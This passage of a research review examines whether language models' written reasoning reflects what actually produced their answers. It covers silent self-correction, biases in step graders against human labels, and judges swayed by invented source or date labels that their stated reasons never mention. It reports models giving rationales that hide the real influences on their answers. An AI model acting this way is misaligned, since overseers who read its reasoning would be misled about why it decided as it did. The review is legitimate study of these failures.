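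The evidence for this explanation is thin. All three benchmarks include questions released before the models' training data ended, mostly in mid-2024, which shows only that memorisation was possible. The direct evidence consists of two cases in which a model filled in missing text from a problem in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Gemini 2.0 Pro was given the opening words of one problem and supplied the length that came next, 11. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told that part of another problem was missing and supplied its initial conditions.

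Neither model was among the five in the study, and the Putnam was not among the three benchmarks. The models also recalled questions, whereas the explanation requires them to recall answers. Arcuschin and colleagues mention that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could sometimes guess a Putnam solution immediately, but not reliably. They suspect that writing a long chain of reasoning makes recall more likely because it produces more text related to the memorised problem, but they say they have no evidence for this.

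The explanation better fits early experiments on programming-contest problems that the models could not have memorised, in which the researchers found no restoration errors. But they don't report how many problems they tried, and programs differ from worked arithmetic.

Memorisation doesn't readily explain why the rate was so much higher on MATH than on GSM8K, since both sets had been public for years. Difficulty could explain it, because the models make more errors on harder problems and the grader probably does too. Researchers could test for memorisation by rerunning the flagged problems with new numbers, as Phan and colleagues did for inserted errors.

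### From workshop paper to published version

The claim about restoration errors weakened as the paper was revised. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2025 workshop version that these errors "explain some, but not all unfaithful CoT" (chain of thought). A fuller, post-workshop revision lists "some evidence of naturally arising restoration errors" among its contributions, although its results section already attributes the cases to likely contamination. The version published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same counts in an appendix titled "Negative Results for Restoration Errors".

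The published version supports the claims that a model grader flagged up to 2.14% of correct responses and that at least one of these contains an unacknowledged contradiction. It does not establish that models detect and repair their own errors, or how often they do. Later papers that cite it as documenting silent correction therefore claim more than the published version does.

Arcuschin and colleagues credit Dziri and colleagues (2023) with identifying corrections made without acknowledgment, but the original definition doesn't require corrections to be unacknowledged. Phan and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had previously documented hidden self-correction in reasoning models.

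### Why the rates are lower than for inserted errors

Phan and colleagues measured how often models gave right answers after wrong reasoning chains. With inserted errors, the rate on GSM8K was 20–78%. Without them, it was 1.9% for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on GSM8K and 0.5% or lower for every other combination of model and problem set.

The models rarely reach a wrong conclusion on these problems, which explains only part of the gap, as the GSM8K figures show when recalculated as a share of just the wrong chains.

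| Model | Wrong chains, original problems | Right answers after a wrong chain, original problems | Right answers after a wrong chain, inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | about 5% | about 35% |
| R1 8B | 17.5% | about 11% | at least 55% |
| R1 14B | 7.3% | about 7% | at least 77% |
| R1 32B | 5.5% | about 9% | at least 74% |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, the overall rate was about 150 times higher with inserted errors. A factor of about 17 comes from nearly every chain being wrong, instead of one in 18. The remaining factor of about eight comes from the model reaching the right answer more often after a wrong chain.

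Phan and colleagues infer that the models don't use their ability to critique a chain unless someone has inserted an error. But the choice of problems could be a simpler explanation. The experimenters inserted errors into every problem, including the large majority that the models could solve, whereas a model makes most of its own errors on problems it finds hard. A model that solved each problem again from scratch would therefore fix most inserted errors but fewer of its own.

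*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. In its experiments, four open models solved fewer than 40% of the problems they had got wrong, even when told where the error was. If a model can't fix an error that someone points out, it is unlikely to fix the same error silently.

The natural errors that Yee and colleagues collected can't be used to estimate the rate of silent correction. They labelled 200 GPT-4 chains with faulty reasoning, 50 from each of their four collections of word problems. They then removed cases where the question was unclear, the reference answer was wrong, or GPT-4 had found the right answer but presented it in the wrong format. All 74 remaining chains were failures. The six that skipped steps resembled unfaithful recoveries only in form.

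The figures from Phan and colleagues also leave out corrections within a chain, because they compare only the chain's conclusion with the final answer. Models make many of these corrections openly. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 unedited responses to mathematics, science and argumentation questions. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per response and the final answer about six times. Most of their wrong steps did not contribute to the final answer. A long chain can therefore contain many errors and still need no silent correction, because the model has openly replaced or abandoned the wrong steps.

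### Broader counts of flawed reasoning

Some recent studies report much higher rates of right answers with flawed reasoning, but they measure something broader than silent correction. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 unedited responses from 15 small open models. On MATH-500, thinking models gave the right answer in 40.8% of responses that contained at least one labelled failure, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. A failure could be a false inference, a skipped step or an argument apparently built backwards from the answer. The last two don't necessarily involve an error that needs correcting.

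Their category of "lucky guess", a correct answer with wrong reasoning, is closer to silent correction. It covered 7.9% of the thinking models' MATH-500 responses and 3.6% of the ordinary models'. But across all the text benchmarks, 46% of lucky guesses contained a visible self-correction, compared with 24% of responses with sound reasoning. The published rates don't measure how many lucky guesses also contain a silent one.

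Advani (2026) reports the highest figures in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, which tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three model judges scored each step 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong, and Advani counted a response as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 44–63% of correct answers on GSM8K came with flawed reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues had flagged at most 0.12% on the same benchmark.

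Model size is unlikely to explain a difference of several hundredfold, though larger models do make fewer errors. Advani's measure counts a solution as flawed even if no later step corrects the flaw and the answer doesn't depend on it. The measure also depends on the solution's length, since one wrong step makes a four-step solution flawed (0.75) but not a five-step one (0.80). GSM8K answers are numbers that a model would seldom reach by luck, so if half the correct solutions contained an error that mattered, silent correction would have to be very common. It seems more likely that the judges marked down many steps that were incomplete or loosely worded.

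Advani's opening example fits the replay test. A model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then gives the product as 12. The product is 16, but 12 is the correct answer to the question.

### Tasks on which strong models still err

Tasks that are hard for current models would give researchers more natural errors to study. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examines ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. In 119 successful runs, language models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked, roughly five per run, and later corrected 451 of them. Unlike a written arithmetic solution, the games respond to each move, so a model can see that its conclusion was wrong. The 451 corrections include silent and open ones.

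In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models counted items in a string. Of 80 correct answers on strings longer than a model could normally handle, 30 came with no completed count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. The written count doesn't explain the answer, but it contains no error for the model to have corrected, and the text shows that the count is unfinished. The visible reasoning also did not lead to the model's answer in 434 of 697 incorrect responses, which a search for silent corrections leaves out.

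## Step graders compared with human labels

Most counts of flawed steps in unedited chains come from step graders. Researchers test these graders by comparing their judgments with human labels for the same steps. The human labellers also follow rules, which vary between datasets.

### Human labels and benchmarks

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The labellers knew each problem's final answer but had no reference solution. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to check, and positive if it also moved the solution forward. They marked all other steps negative.

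For about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first negative step in a solution. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current grader, because these would improve it the most. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, although 73.1% of the steps were right. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, so the human labels must contain some errors too.

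Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are right, so ten steps at 0.98 each give about 0.82. When the model chose among many attempts at each of 500 held-out problems, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers. These results show that the process reward model is useful for choosing solutions, but it could still mark many individual steps wrongly.

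ProcessBench, where a grader looks for the first wrong step in a solution, tests the marks more directly. If *a* is the grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and *b* its accuracy on sound ones, its score is

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*),

which is zero for a grader that approves everything. The table gives scores published by Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. The first three columns of results cover problems from the MATH collection, and the last averages four collections.

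| Grader | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 54.4 | 76.6 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 46.3 | 93.1 | 61.8 | 61.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, trained | 18.0 | 82.0 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained | 68.0 | 90.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |

All four models date from early 2025 or before. The newer GPT-5-mini marked 81.4% of individual ProcessBench steps correctly in tests by Murugaboopathy and colleagues. Its accuracy ranged from 94.6% on school arithmetic to 72.3% on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems. Marking single steps is easier than finding the exact first error, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

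A grader can also score low because its training labels define errors differently from the benchmark. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a grader whose training labels mark the first unjustified step, even if the step is true. As training went on, the number of solutions in which the grader flagged a step before the one ProcessBench labels as the error rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in labelling explains most of the grader's shortfall on ProcessBench, but nobody has audited the early flags to confirm this.

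Its labels come from translating each step into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Some labelling errors remain. In one printed example, the mathematics is sound, but the step counts as wrong because the translation refers to a library theorem in a form that Lean doesn't accept.

A third benchmark, PRMBench, uses correct solutions altered to introduce specific kinds of error, so the location of each error is known. As with the inserted errors discussed earlier, a grader that finds these may still miss the mistakes that models make on their own.

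### A grader that gets stricter along the chain

Murugaboopathy and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of where a step grader's errors fall, as part of their work on a correction method called LUCID. They had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 PRM800K steps from 90,340 solutions, with the earlier steps of each solution in the prompt. (An appendix gives the model version as GPT-5.4-mini, the name of one of the 21 judges compared earlier.)

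The grader approved 83.1% of the steps, while the human labelers approved 91.3%. The table divides the chains into fifths. Bias is the grader's approval rate minus the human rate, in percentage points.

| Place in chain | Steps | Approved by humans | Approved by grader | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 169,941 | 89.7% | 92.4% | +2.7 |
| Second fifth | 134,252 | 92.3% | 88.3% | −4.0 |
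| Third fifth | 127,571 | 92.3% | 82.0% | −10.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 114,709 | 91.2% | 74.1% | −17.2 |
| Last fifth | 48,217 | 92.1% | 59.9% | −32.2 |

The human approval rate hardly changes along the chain, but the grader's falls by more than 30 points. An auditor who relied on this grader would wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning gets much worse towards the end.

The place effect also varies with the type of step.

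| Step type | First fifth | Third fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | +2.6 | −2.2 | −12.0 |
| Strategy | +3.5 | −1.0 | −14.7 |
| Inference | −7.3 | −12.9 | −27.9 |
| Verification | +13.7 | −15.1 | −30.2 |
| Computation | −2.5 | −13.8 | −34.4 |
| Restatement | +9.7 | −3.3 | −43.9 |

A restatement, such as "Thus the answer is 42," rephrases something without adding content. The grader was too lenient on restatements at the start of a chain and rejected far too many at the end. Over the whole dataset, it was strictest on computation (−14.8) and verification (−14.5). The figures for verification are less certain because GPT-5-mini also sorted the steps into types, and when another language model, GLM-5.2, classified a sample of 200 steps, it agreed with only 12% of the verification labels.

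Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest three causes. The grader may judge a step more strictly as the text before it gets longer, it may confuse the soundness of a step with the correctness of the final answer, and later steps tend to be longer and more complex. They did not test these explanations separately.

The reported figures show that long steps can't be the main cause. The grader's bias was about −30 points on steps of more than 200 characters, but only about 18,000 steps were that long. Even if all of them were in the last fifth, the shorter steps there would need an average bias of about −34 points to produce the overall figure.

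The tendency varies in strength between models. On a shared sample of 1,000 steps, the correlation between a step's position and the grader's error was −0.25 for GPT-5-mini and −0.12 for GLM-5.2. Both correlations are small, so position predicts little about the error on any single step, even though it shifts the averages a great deal.

### Could the labelling rules produce the place effect?

Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted only positive steps as sound, so they grouped neutral steps with mistakes. A neutral step is correct by PRM800K's definition, and Lightman and colleagues got their best results in choosing solutions when they counted neutral steps as positive.

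Counting neutral steps as unsound could exaggerate the effect of position. Many solutions open by restating the task, which is correct but makes no progress. A grader that approves these steps will look too lenient at the start of the chain, so its later strictness will look like a bigger change. However, humans withheld approval from only 10.3% of steps in the first fifth. If all of those were neutral and counted as sound, the bias there would be −7.6 points instead of +2.7, and the difference between the first and last fifths would shrink from 34.9 points to 24.6, assuming that none of the late unsound steps were neutral.

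Because labeling stops at the first mistake, a solution's late steps are in the data only if people found no mistake in the earlier ones. In complete chains, mistakes carry forward, so more of the late steps are wrong. If people had approved only 60% of late steps, the grader's 59.9% would have looked almost perfectly calibrated.

The rule may also make the late steps easier. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, found that the position of the first error depends strongly on a problem's difficulty, and that errors tend to come earlier in harder problems. The late steps in PRM800K may therefore come disproportionately from easier problems. In the data that GPT-5-mini graded, the last fifth contains 48,217 steps from a set of 90,340 solutions, so at least 47% of the solutions have no steps in it.

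The bias of −32.2 points may therefore not carry over to complete chains. It still reflects disagreement with people, because the grader must have rejected at least 32.2% of the steps in the last fifth that humans had approved. A rule about when to stop labelling can't explain why the grader rejected those steps.

The data also contain fewer mistakes than expected. If 85.8% of the 90,340 solutions ended at a mistake, as in PRM800K overall, they should contain about 77,500 negative steps. The study's figures imply only about 52,000 unsound steps, including neutral ones. Human approval should also drop in the last fifth of each solution, where most of the first mistakes ought to be, but it doesn't. The researchers' filtering must have removed many of the mistakes, though they don't describe how it worked. They may have rebuilt each solution from the steps that labellers had accepted, which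 would leave out the mistake that ended the labelling.

If so, many of the remaining "unsound" steps are neutral ones that contain no error. This would make the grader look worse at finding mistakes than it is, but it wouldn't create a position effect. The grader's F1 for detecting unsound steps was 0.15 on PRM800K and 0.52 on ProcessBench. Part of that difference could come from errors being more common in ProcessBench, since F1 tends to rise with the error rate.

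A better test would use complete chains in which people had marked every step, and compare early and late steps from the same chains.

### Telling the grader about its bias

LUCID tries to correct a grader by describing its errors to it. It works as follows:

1. People label a sample of steps, and the researchers calculate the grader's bias overall, by step type and by place. They go on only if the overall bias is more than 2 points and more than twice its standard error.
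2. They add a summary to the grading prompt. For GPT-5-mini, it gave the overall approval rates, the bias on computation and verification steps, and the correlation with place. It also told the grader to judge late steps of those two types less conservatively.
3. The grader marks new steps with this prompt. The researchers keep the new marks only if the calibration gap shrinks on a fresh sample of human labels.

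The calibration gap is the absolute difference between the grader's approval rate and the human one. On 1,000 new PRM800K steps, one round of feedback cut the gap from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. The published rates imply the following counts.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps approved | 772 | 840 |
| Sound steps rejected | 144 | 76 |
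| Unsound steps rejected | 18 | 17 |
| Unsound steps approved | 66 | 67 |

Almost all the improvement comes from the grader rejecting fewer sound steps. It found 18 of the 84 unsound steps before feedback and 17 after. After feedback, the calibration gap is small because 76 wrong rejections nearly cancel 67 wrong approvals, much as opposite flips cancel when measuring a pairwise judge's lean toward one position.

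Accuracy is also misleading here, because a grader that approved every step would score 91.6%. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where guessing would score 50%, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. Murugaboopathy and colleagues conclude that the feedback makes the grader less strict without making it better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. The counts support this, although the same doubts about which steps are unsound apply.

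The details in the summary made little difference. Telling the grader only about its overall bias improved accuracy by 6.3 points on average, while telling it only about the effect of a step's position improved accuracy by 2.3. In a separate test on the second half of chains, feedback reduced the bias from −18.4 points to −8.5, so a single message for the whole chain left much of the grader's strictness toward later steps.

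Feedback can also make a well-calibrated grader worse. GLM-5.2's gap grew from 1.4 to 2.3 points when it received the summary written for GPT-5-mini. On ProcessBench, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 10.7 points on Omni-MATH, where its gap had been largest, but fell by 2.2 points on school arithmetic, where it was already accurate.

The researchers also used a statistical model to predict the human label from the grader's mark and the step's type, position and length. When they used the average step score to choose one solution per problem, the chosen answer was correct 15.2% of the time with the raw marks, 28.9% with the statistical model's predictions and 27.5% with the human labels. The human figure is surprisingly low, because under Lightman and colleagues' rules nearly every wrong solution should contain a negative step, so complete labels should separate right solutions from wrong ones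 fairly well. Mistakes missing from the labels could explain this, and so could counting neutral steps as unsound, which penalises correct solutions that include them.

### Comparing candidate next steps

A grader can also compare possible next steps in pairs. This should reduce the effect of a step's place in the chain when both candidates come at the same point, since any extra strictness applies to both. But the order of the candidates in the prompt can then affect the grader's choice again.

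*Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version called C-ToT. A model proposes several next steps, and the program pairs them at random. GPT-3.5 picks the more promising step in each pair, and the winners are compared again until only a few remain. The model then continues from those. Rejected steps can return in later rounds, so the system can recover from a bad choice, but some comparisons are then between steps from different places in the reasoning.

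C-ToT solved 61.4% of a set of 254 algebra questions, compared with 57.1% for a similar search that scored each step separately. The pairwise comparisons accounted for only part of this gain. When the researchers changed only the scoring in the similar search, replacing separate scores with pairwise comparisons, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 59.0%, or about five more questions. On a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the same replacement raised the success rate from 34.3% to 36.3%.

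The paper doesn't test the same two steps in both orders. Random pairing prevents the method from always favouring steps that the model proposed first, but it doesn't make any single comparison independent of order. A second version of C-ToT repeats a comparison up to three times with different wording, which can reduce random variation. However, the printed wordings all present the candidates as 1 and 2, so a majority vote wouldn't remove a preference for the first candidate if the order stayed the same.

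The prompt for the number puzzle may encourage such a preference. It includes a worked example in which both candidates can reach 24. The explanation given is to select one at random, and the answer is 1.

Order effects could add up over the rounds. With eight candidates, the best has to win three comparisons. If order gave it a 10% chance of losing each one, it would win all three only 73% of the time. The real rate is unknown, but candidate next steps are often similar, and order has influenced judges of whole answers most when the answers were similar.

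### How repaired errors spoil step labels

Developers often label steps automatically by the continuation rule, which counts a step as right if a model continuing from it reaches the correct answer often enough. A wrong step can therefore be labeled right if the model corrects the error as it continues.

The triangle with legs of 5 and 12 shows the problem. Suppose a chain has these five steps:

1. The square of the hypotenuse is 5² + 12² = 169.
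2. The hypotenuse is 16.
3. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 16 = 33.
4. The square root of 169 is 13, so the hypotenuse is 13.
5. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

The table labels the chain under four rules. The last column assumes that a model continues the chain eight times from each step, and the success counts in brackets are invented.

| Step | Each step on its merits | PRM800K | First-error rule | Continuation rule |
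|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right (8 of 8) |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right (3 of 8) |
| 3 | Wrong | No label | Wrong | Right (2 of 8) |
| 4 | Right | No label | Wrong | Right (8 of 8) |
| 5 | Right | No label | Wrong | Right (8 of 8) |

The first column follows rules like those in *VersaPRM* (2025), under which a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good. The first-error rule, which appears in *AutoPRM* (2024), counts every step before the first significant error as correct and every later one as incorrect. It therefore wrongly penalises the repair in step 4, and the continuation rule wrongly approves the error in step 2.

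PRM800K avoids both mistakes. However, its labellers never continued a solution from a negative step, so a grader trained only on this dataset has no labelled examples of a model recovering from an error.

The continuation rule in the table is what Xie and colleagues call hard estimation, in which one successful continuation is enough. If a model recovers from a wrong step with probability *p*, and each of *K* continuations is independent, the step gets a false label of "right" with probability

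1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

With *p* = 0.2 and *K* = 8, this is 83%. Soft estimation uses the success rate as the label, so the step would get 0.2 on average. This helps, but it also gives low labels to sound steps on problems that the model usually fails.

Using a more capable model for the continuations doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate, since it may also be better at repairing errors. Xie and colleagues compared hard-estimation labels with human labels from PRM800K. The labels matched 63.1% of the time when the continuations came from a general-purpose Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and 65.5% of the time when they came from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

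### Two remedies

Xie and colleagues add a judge that reads the successful continuations. A continuation no longer counts as evidence that a step was right if it later explicitly corrects that step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the continuations and a judge of the same size, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0% to 68.2%. A judge twice as large raised it to 71.0%.

They then trained graders on the corrected labels and added a second method, which replaces a label with the grader's own prediction when the prediction strongly contradicts it. The table shows the average ProcessBench F1 and the accuracy of answers chosen from eight attempts at each problem.

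| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing explicit corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After also revising labels during training | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Using the grader trained on uncorrected labels to choose answers was less accurate than making a single ordinary attempt at each problem, which was right 72.7% of the time. The best version barely beat a majority vote among the eight attempts, at 75.8%. The improvement is much clearer in finding wrong steps than in choosing answers.

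The first stage looks only for explicit corrections, so it will miss many silent ones. In the triangle example, step 4 gives the right hypotenuse without withdrawing the 16, and a judge might not treat that as a correction. If the continuation went straight from 16 to a perimeter of 30, there would be no correcting step for the judge to find. The second stage might fix some of the resulting labeling errors, but the published results don't separate silent corrections from explicit ones.

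Sun and colleagues developed a remedy that doesn't depend on the wording. Their paper includes an example in which step 6 of a solution contains an obvious error and a model continuing from it still reaches the right answer. They compare the model's success after a step with its success from the bare question:

contribution = success after the step / success from the question alone.

A step counts as right only if its contribution is above 0.5. The calculation weights each continuation by its probability under the model instead of simply counting successes. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time from scratch but only 30% of the time after a certain step, the contribution is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, and the step counts as wrong. Hard estimation would probably have marked it as right.

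They used this method to build Epic50k, a training set of 50,000 steps. A grader trained on it chose among 128 attempts at each MATH problem. When Phi-3-mini wrote the attempts, the chosen answer was right 57.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for a grader trained on PRM800K and 48.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels. With Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 38.0%, 35.8% and 34.6%. PRM800K is 16 times larger than Epic50k, and it gave better results for a third model once the researchers used more than 500,000 of its labels.

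The threshold works only if errors greatly reduce a model's chance of success. In the insertion experiments by Silver and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate after an error in its own opening was 0.45 times its normal rate, so the method would usually catch such an error. For DeepSeek-R1 the ratio was 0.93, so if it wrote the continuations, most wrong steps would count as right. Sun and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which probably recover from errors less often.

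### Flawed steps in chains with correct answers

A chain with a bad step can reach the right answer without repairing the error. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied chains in which a model answers questions from supplied documents or reasons from a passage. People marked a step unfaithful if it made a claim that the supplied text neither stated nor implied. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer.

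Here "unfaithful" describes a step's relation to the source text, not to what produced the model's answer. A step that uses a true fact from the model's training data is unfaithful if the documents don't contain that fact. Nothing in such a step needs correcting, so the 49.5% is not a rate of silent correction.

The rate is also not typical of such chains, because the researchers selected the 437 chains in the human-labelled test set for disagreement among three model judges about their steps. Chains with obvious errors, on which all three judges would agree, are less likely to be in the set, and those errors might lead to wrong answers more often. The human labels seem fairly reliable, since pairs of annotators agreed well on which steps were unfaithful (κ = 0.82).

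Agreement was much lower for some of the labels in *PRO-Step* (2026), which describes a step grader for models that search for documents as they answer. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the training labels. The researchers labelled 50 of the chains themselves and agreed with 84% of the model's step labels. In an audit by a stronger model, agreement was high for steps that gave an answer (κ = 0.82), moderate for searches (0.52) and close to chance for reasoning steps (0.12). The paper attributes the last figure to the difficulty of judging whether a reasoning step adds anything useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but they are where a silent correction would be most likely to appear.

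## Whether judges' written reasons mention what swayed them

People often read a judge's reasons to check that its verdict rests on the quality of the answers. This check works only if the reasons mention whatever else affected the verdict. Research on whether they do began with models that explained their answers to multiple-choice questions.

### Examples whose answer was always (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models a few answered example questions, with the options reordered so that the right one was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A) on a new question, even when it was wrong. In their written reasoning, the models argued for (A) on its merits and did not mention the pattern in the examples.

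The models picked up a preference for (A) from examples in their prompt. This isn't quite position bias as defined for judges, because a judge with position bias favours a position without such examples.

Later papers often cite the study for a fall in accuracy of up to 36 points. Barez and colleagues attribute the fall to the reordered options, but Turpin and colleagues also tested two other kinds of bias, including a plain hint in which the user says which answer they think is right. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), including Turpin, tested both the reordering and the hint on GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The always-(A) examples had too little effect to be usable, while the hint cut accuracy from 62% to 48%. The two studies used different questions, so this doesn't settle where the 36 points came from, but it makes the hint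 a likelier source than the reordering. The figure is therefore not safe evidence of an order effect.

Readers can detect only some of this biased reasoning, even when they read carefully. Chua and colleagues reviewed 363 GPT-3.5 responses to exam questions whose prompts contained a hint or some other bias. About half gave the answer the bias favoured. The reasoning for that answer contradicted itself or had other obvious faults in 24% of all responses, but in 27% it was coherent and supported the wrong answer.

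### Reversed questions

In those experiments, researchers planted something in the prompt to sway the model. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in ordinary prompts, using pairs of reversed questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They built 4,834 pairs about properties such as film release dates and the locations of places. In each pair, the correct answer is yes to one question and no to the other. The models answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

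A pair counts as unfaithful if it meets three criteria:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points, which means that at least 15 of its 20 answers are the same word.
2. Over all questions about the same property and comparison, the model's share of yes answers is at least 5 points away from 50%.
3. The question that the model gets wrong more often is one where the correct answer goes against this overall preference.

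In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one printed chain it correctly explains that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. Asked the reverse question, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the printed chain for that question, it argues that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Only a reader who saw both chains would notice that the model had changed its standard.

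The table gives the share of unfaithful pairs for eight of the models.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest rate, which represents two pairs, is partly due to unanswered questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a thinking limit of 1,024 tokens in that test, and on 27% of the questions it failed at least once to give a definite yes or no. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, this happened on 6.5% of the questions, and slightly more pairs were unfaithful. In about 80% of those unfaithful pairs, the model had sometimes declined to answer under the shorter limit.

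Unclear questions could also account for some of the lowest rates. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered the pairs heavily, which brought the range of rates down from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That is too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's result, but it is more than the total rate for several newer models.

Alternatively, the wording of a question may change which facts the model recalls. The model might recall one release date for a film when asked a question and a different date when asked the reversed question. Its two answers would then contradict each other even though each chain correctly reported what the model had recalled. The three criteria don't exclude this explanation, because if recall varied at random, about half of the resulting contradictions would by chance match the model's overall preference for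 yes or no.

Arcuschin and colleagues answer this objection by examining how the chains differ in the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs. In a median of 18% of these pairs, the model used the same facts for both questions but argued differently, as in the river example. Differences in recall can't explain those cases. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed. The researchers suspect that the models selected facts to suit an answer, partly because the changes were systematic, but recall remains a plausible explanation for these pairs. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the cases, and it agreed only moderately with other raters.

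### False labels for source and date

Two studies of judges made a similar comparison using labels. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of explanatory answers from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. After the two texts, the prompt gave invented labels stating who had written each one (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or when (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the labels and kept the texts in the same order.

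They measured the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the labels are swapped (the verdict shift rate) and the share of written reasons that mention the label (the cue acknowledgement rate).

The published shift figures give the first text's share of wins with one label minus its share with the other, which is not quite what this definition describes. For example, GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. Changes in opposite directions cancel, as they do in a judge's lean, so the published shifts are lower limits on the share of verdicts that depended on the labels.

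GPT-4o shifted towards the newer date by 16 points on stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 16 on ELI5 and 4 on stories. GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those from an unknown source by 18 points on ELI5, and Gemini favoured "human" stories over "language model" ones by 22. None of the reasons either judge gave mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

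The smallest shifts may be due to chance. A shift of 4 points on 100 pairs could mean that four verdicts moved towards a label and none moved away from it. If verdicts were equally likely to move either way, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the results for date labels with five of the judges. Shifts are in percentage points towards the newer date.

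| Judge | ELI5: shift | ELI5: reasons mentioning the date | Stories: shift | Stories: reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had the largest shift on stories, at 71 points, and never mentioned the date.

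Gemma 3 and Qwen3 are clear exceptions on ELI5. They often mentioned the date, but their verdicts shifted about as much as those of judges that never did. They mentioned education labels even more often, in 58% and 76% of their reasons. On stories, both judges almost never mentioned the date, but their verdicts still shifted by about 30 points. Finding that Qwen3 mentions labels when judging explanations is therefore not enough to conclude that it will do so when judging fiction.

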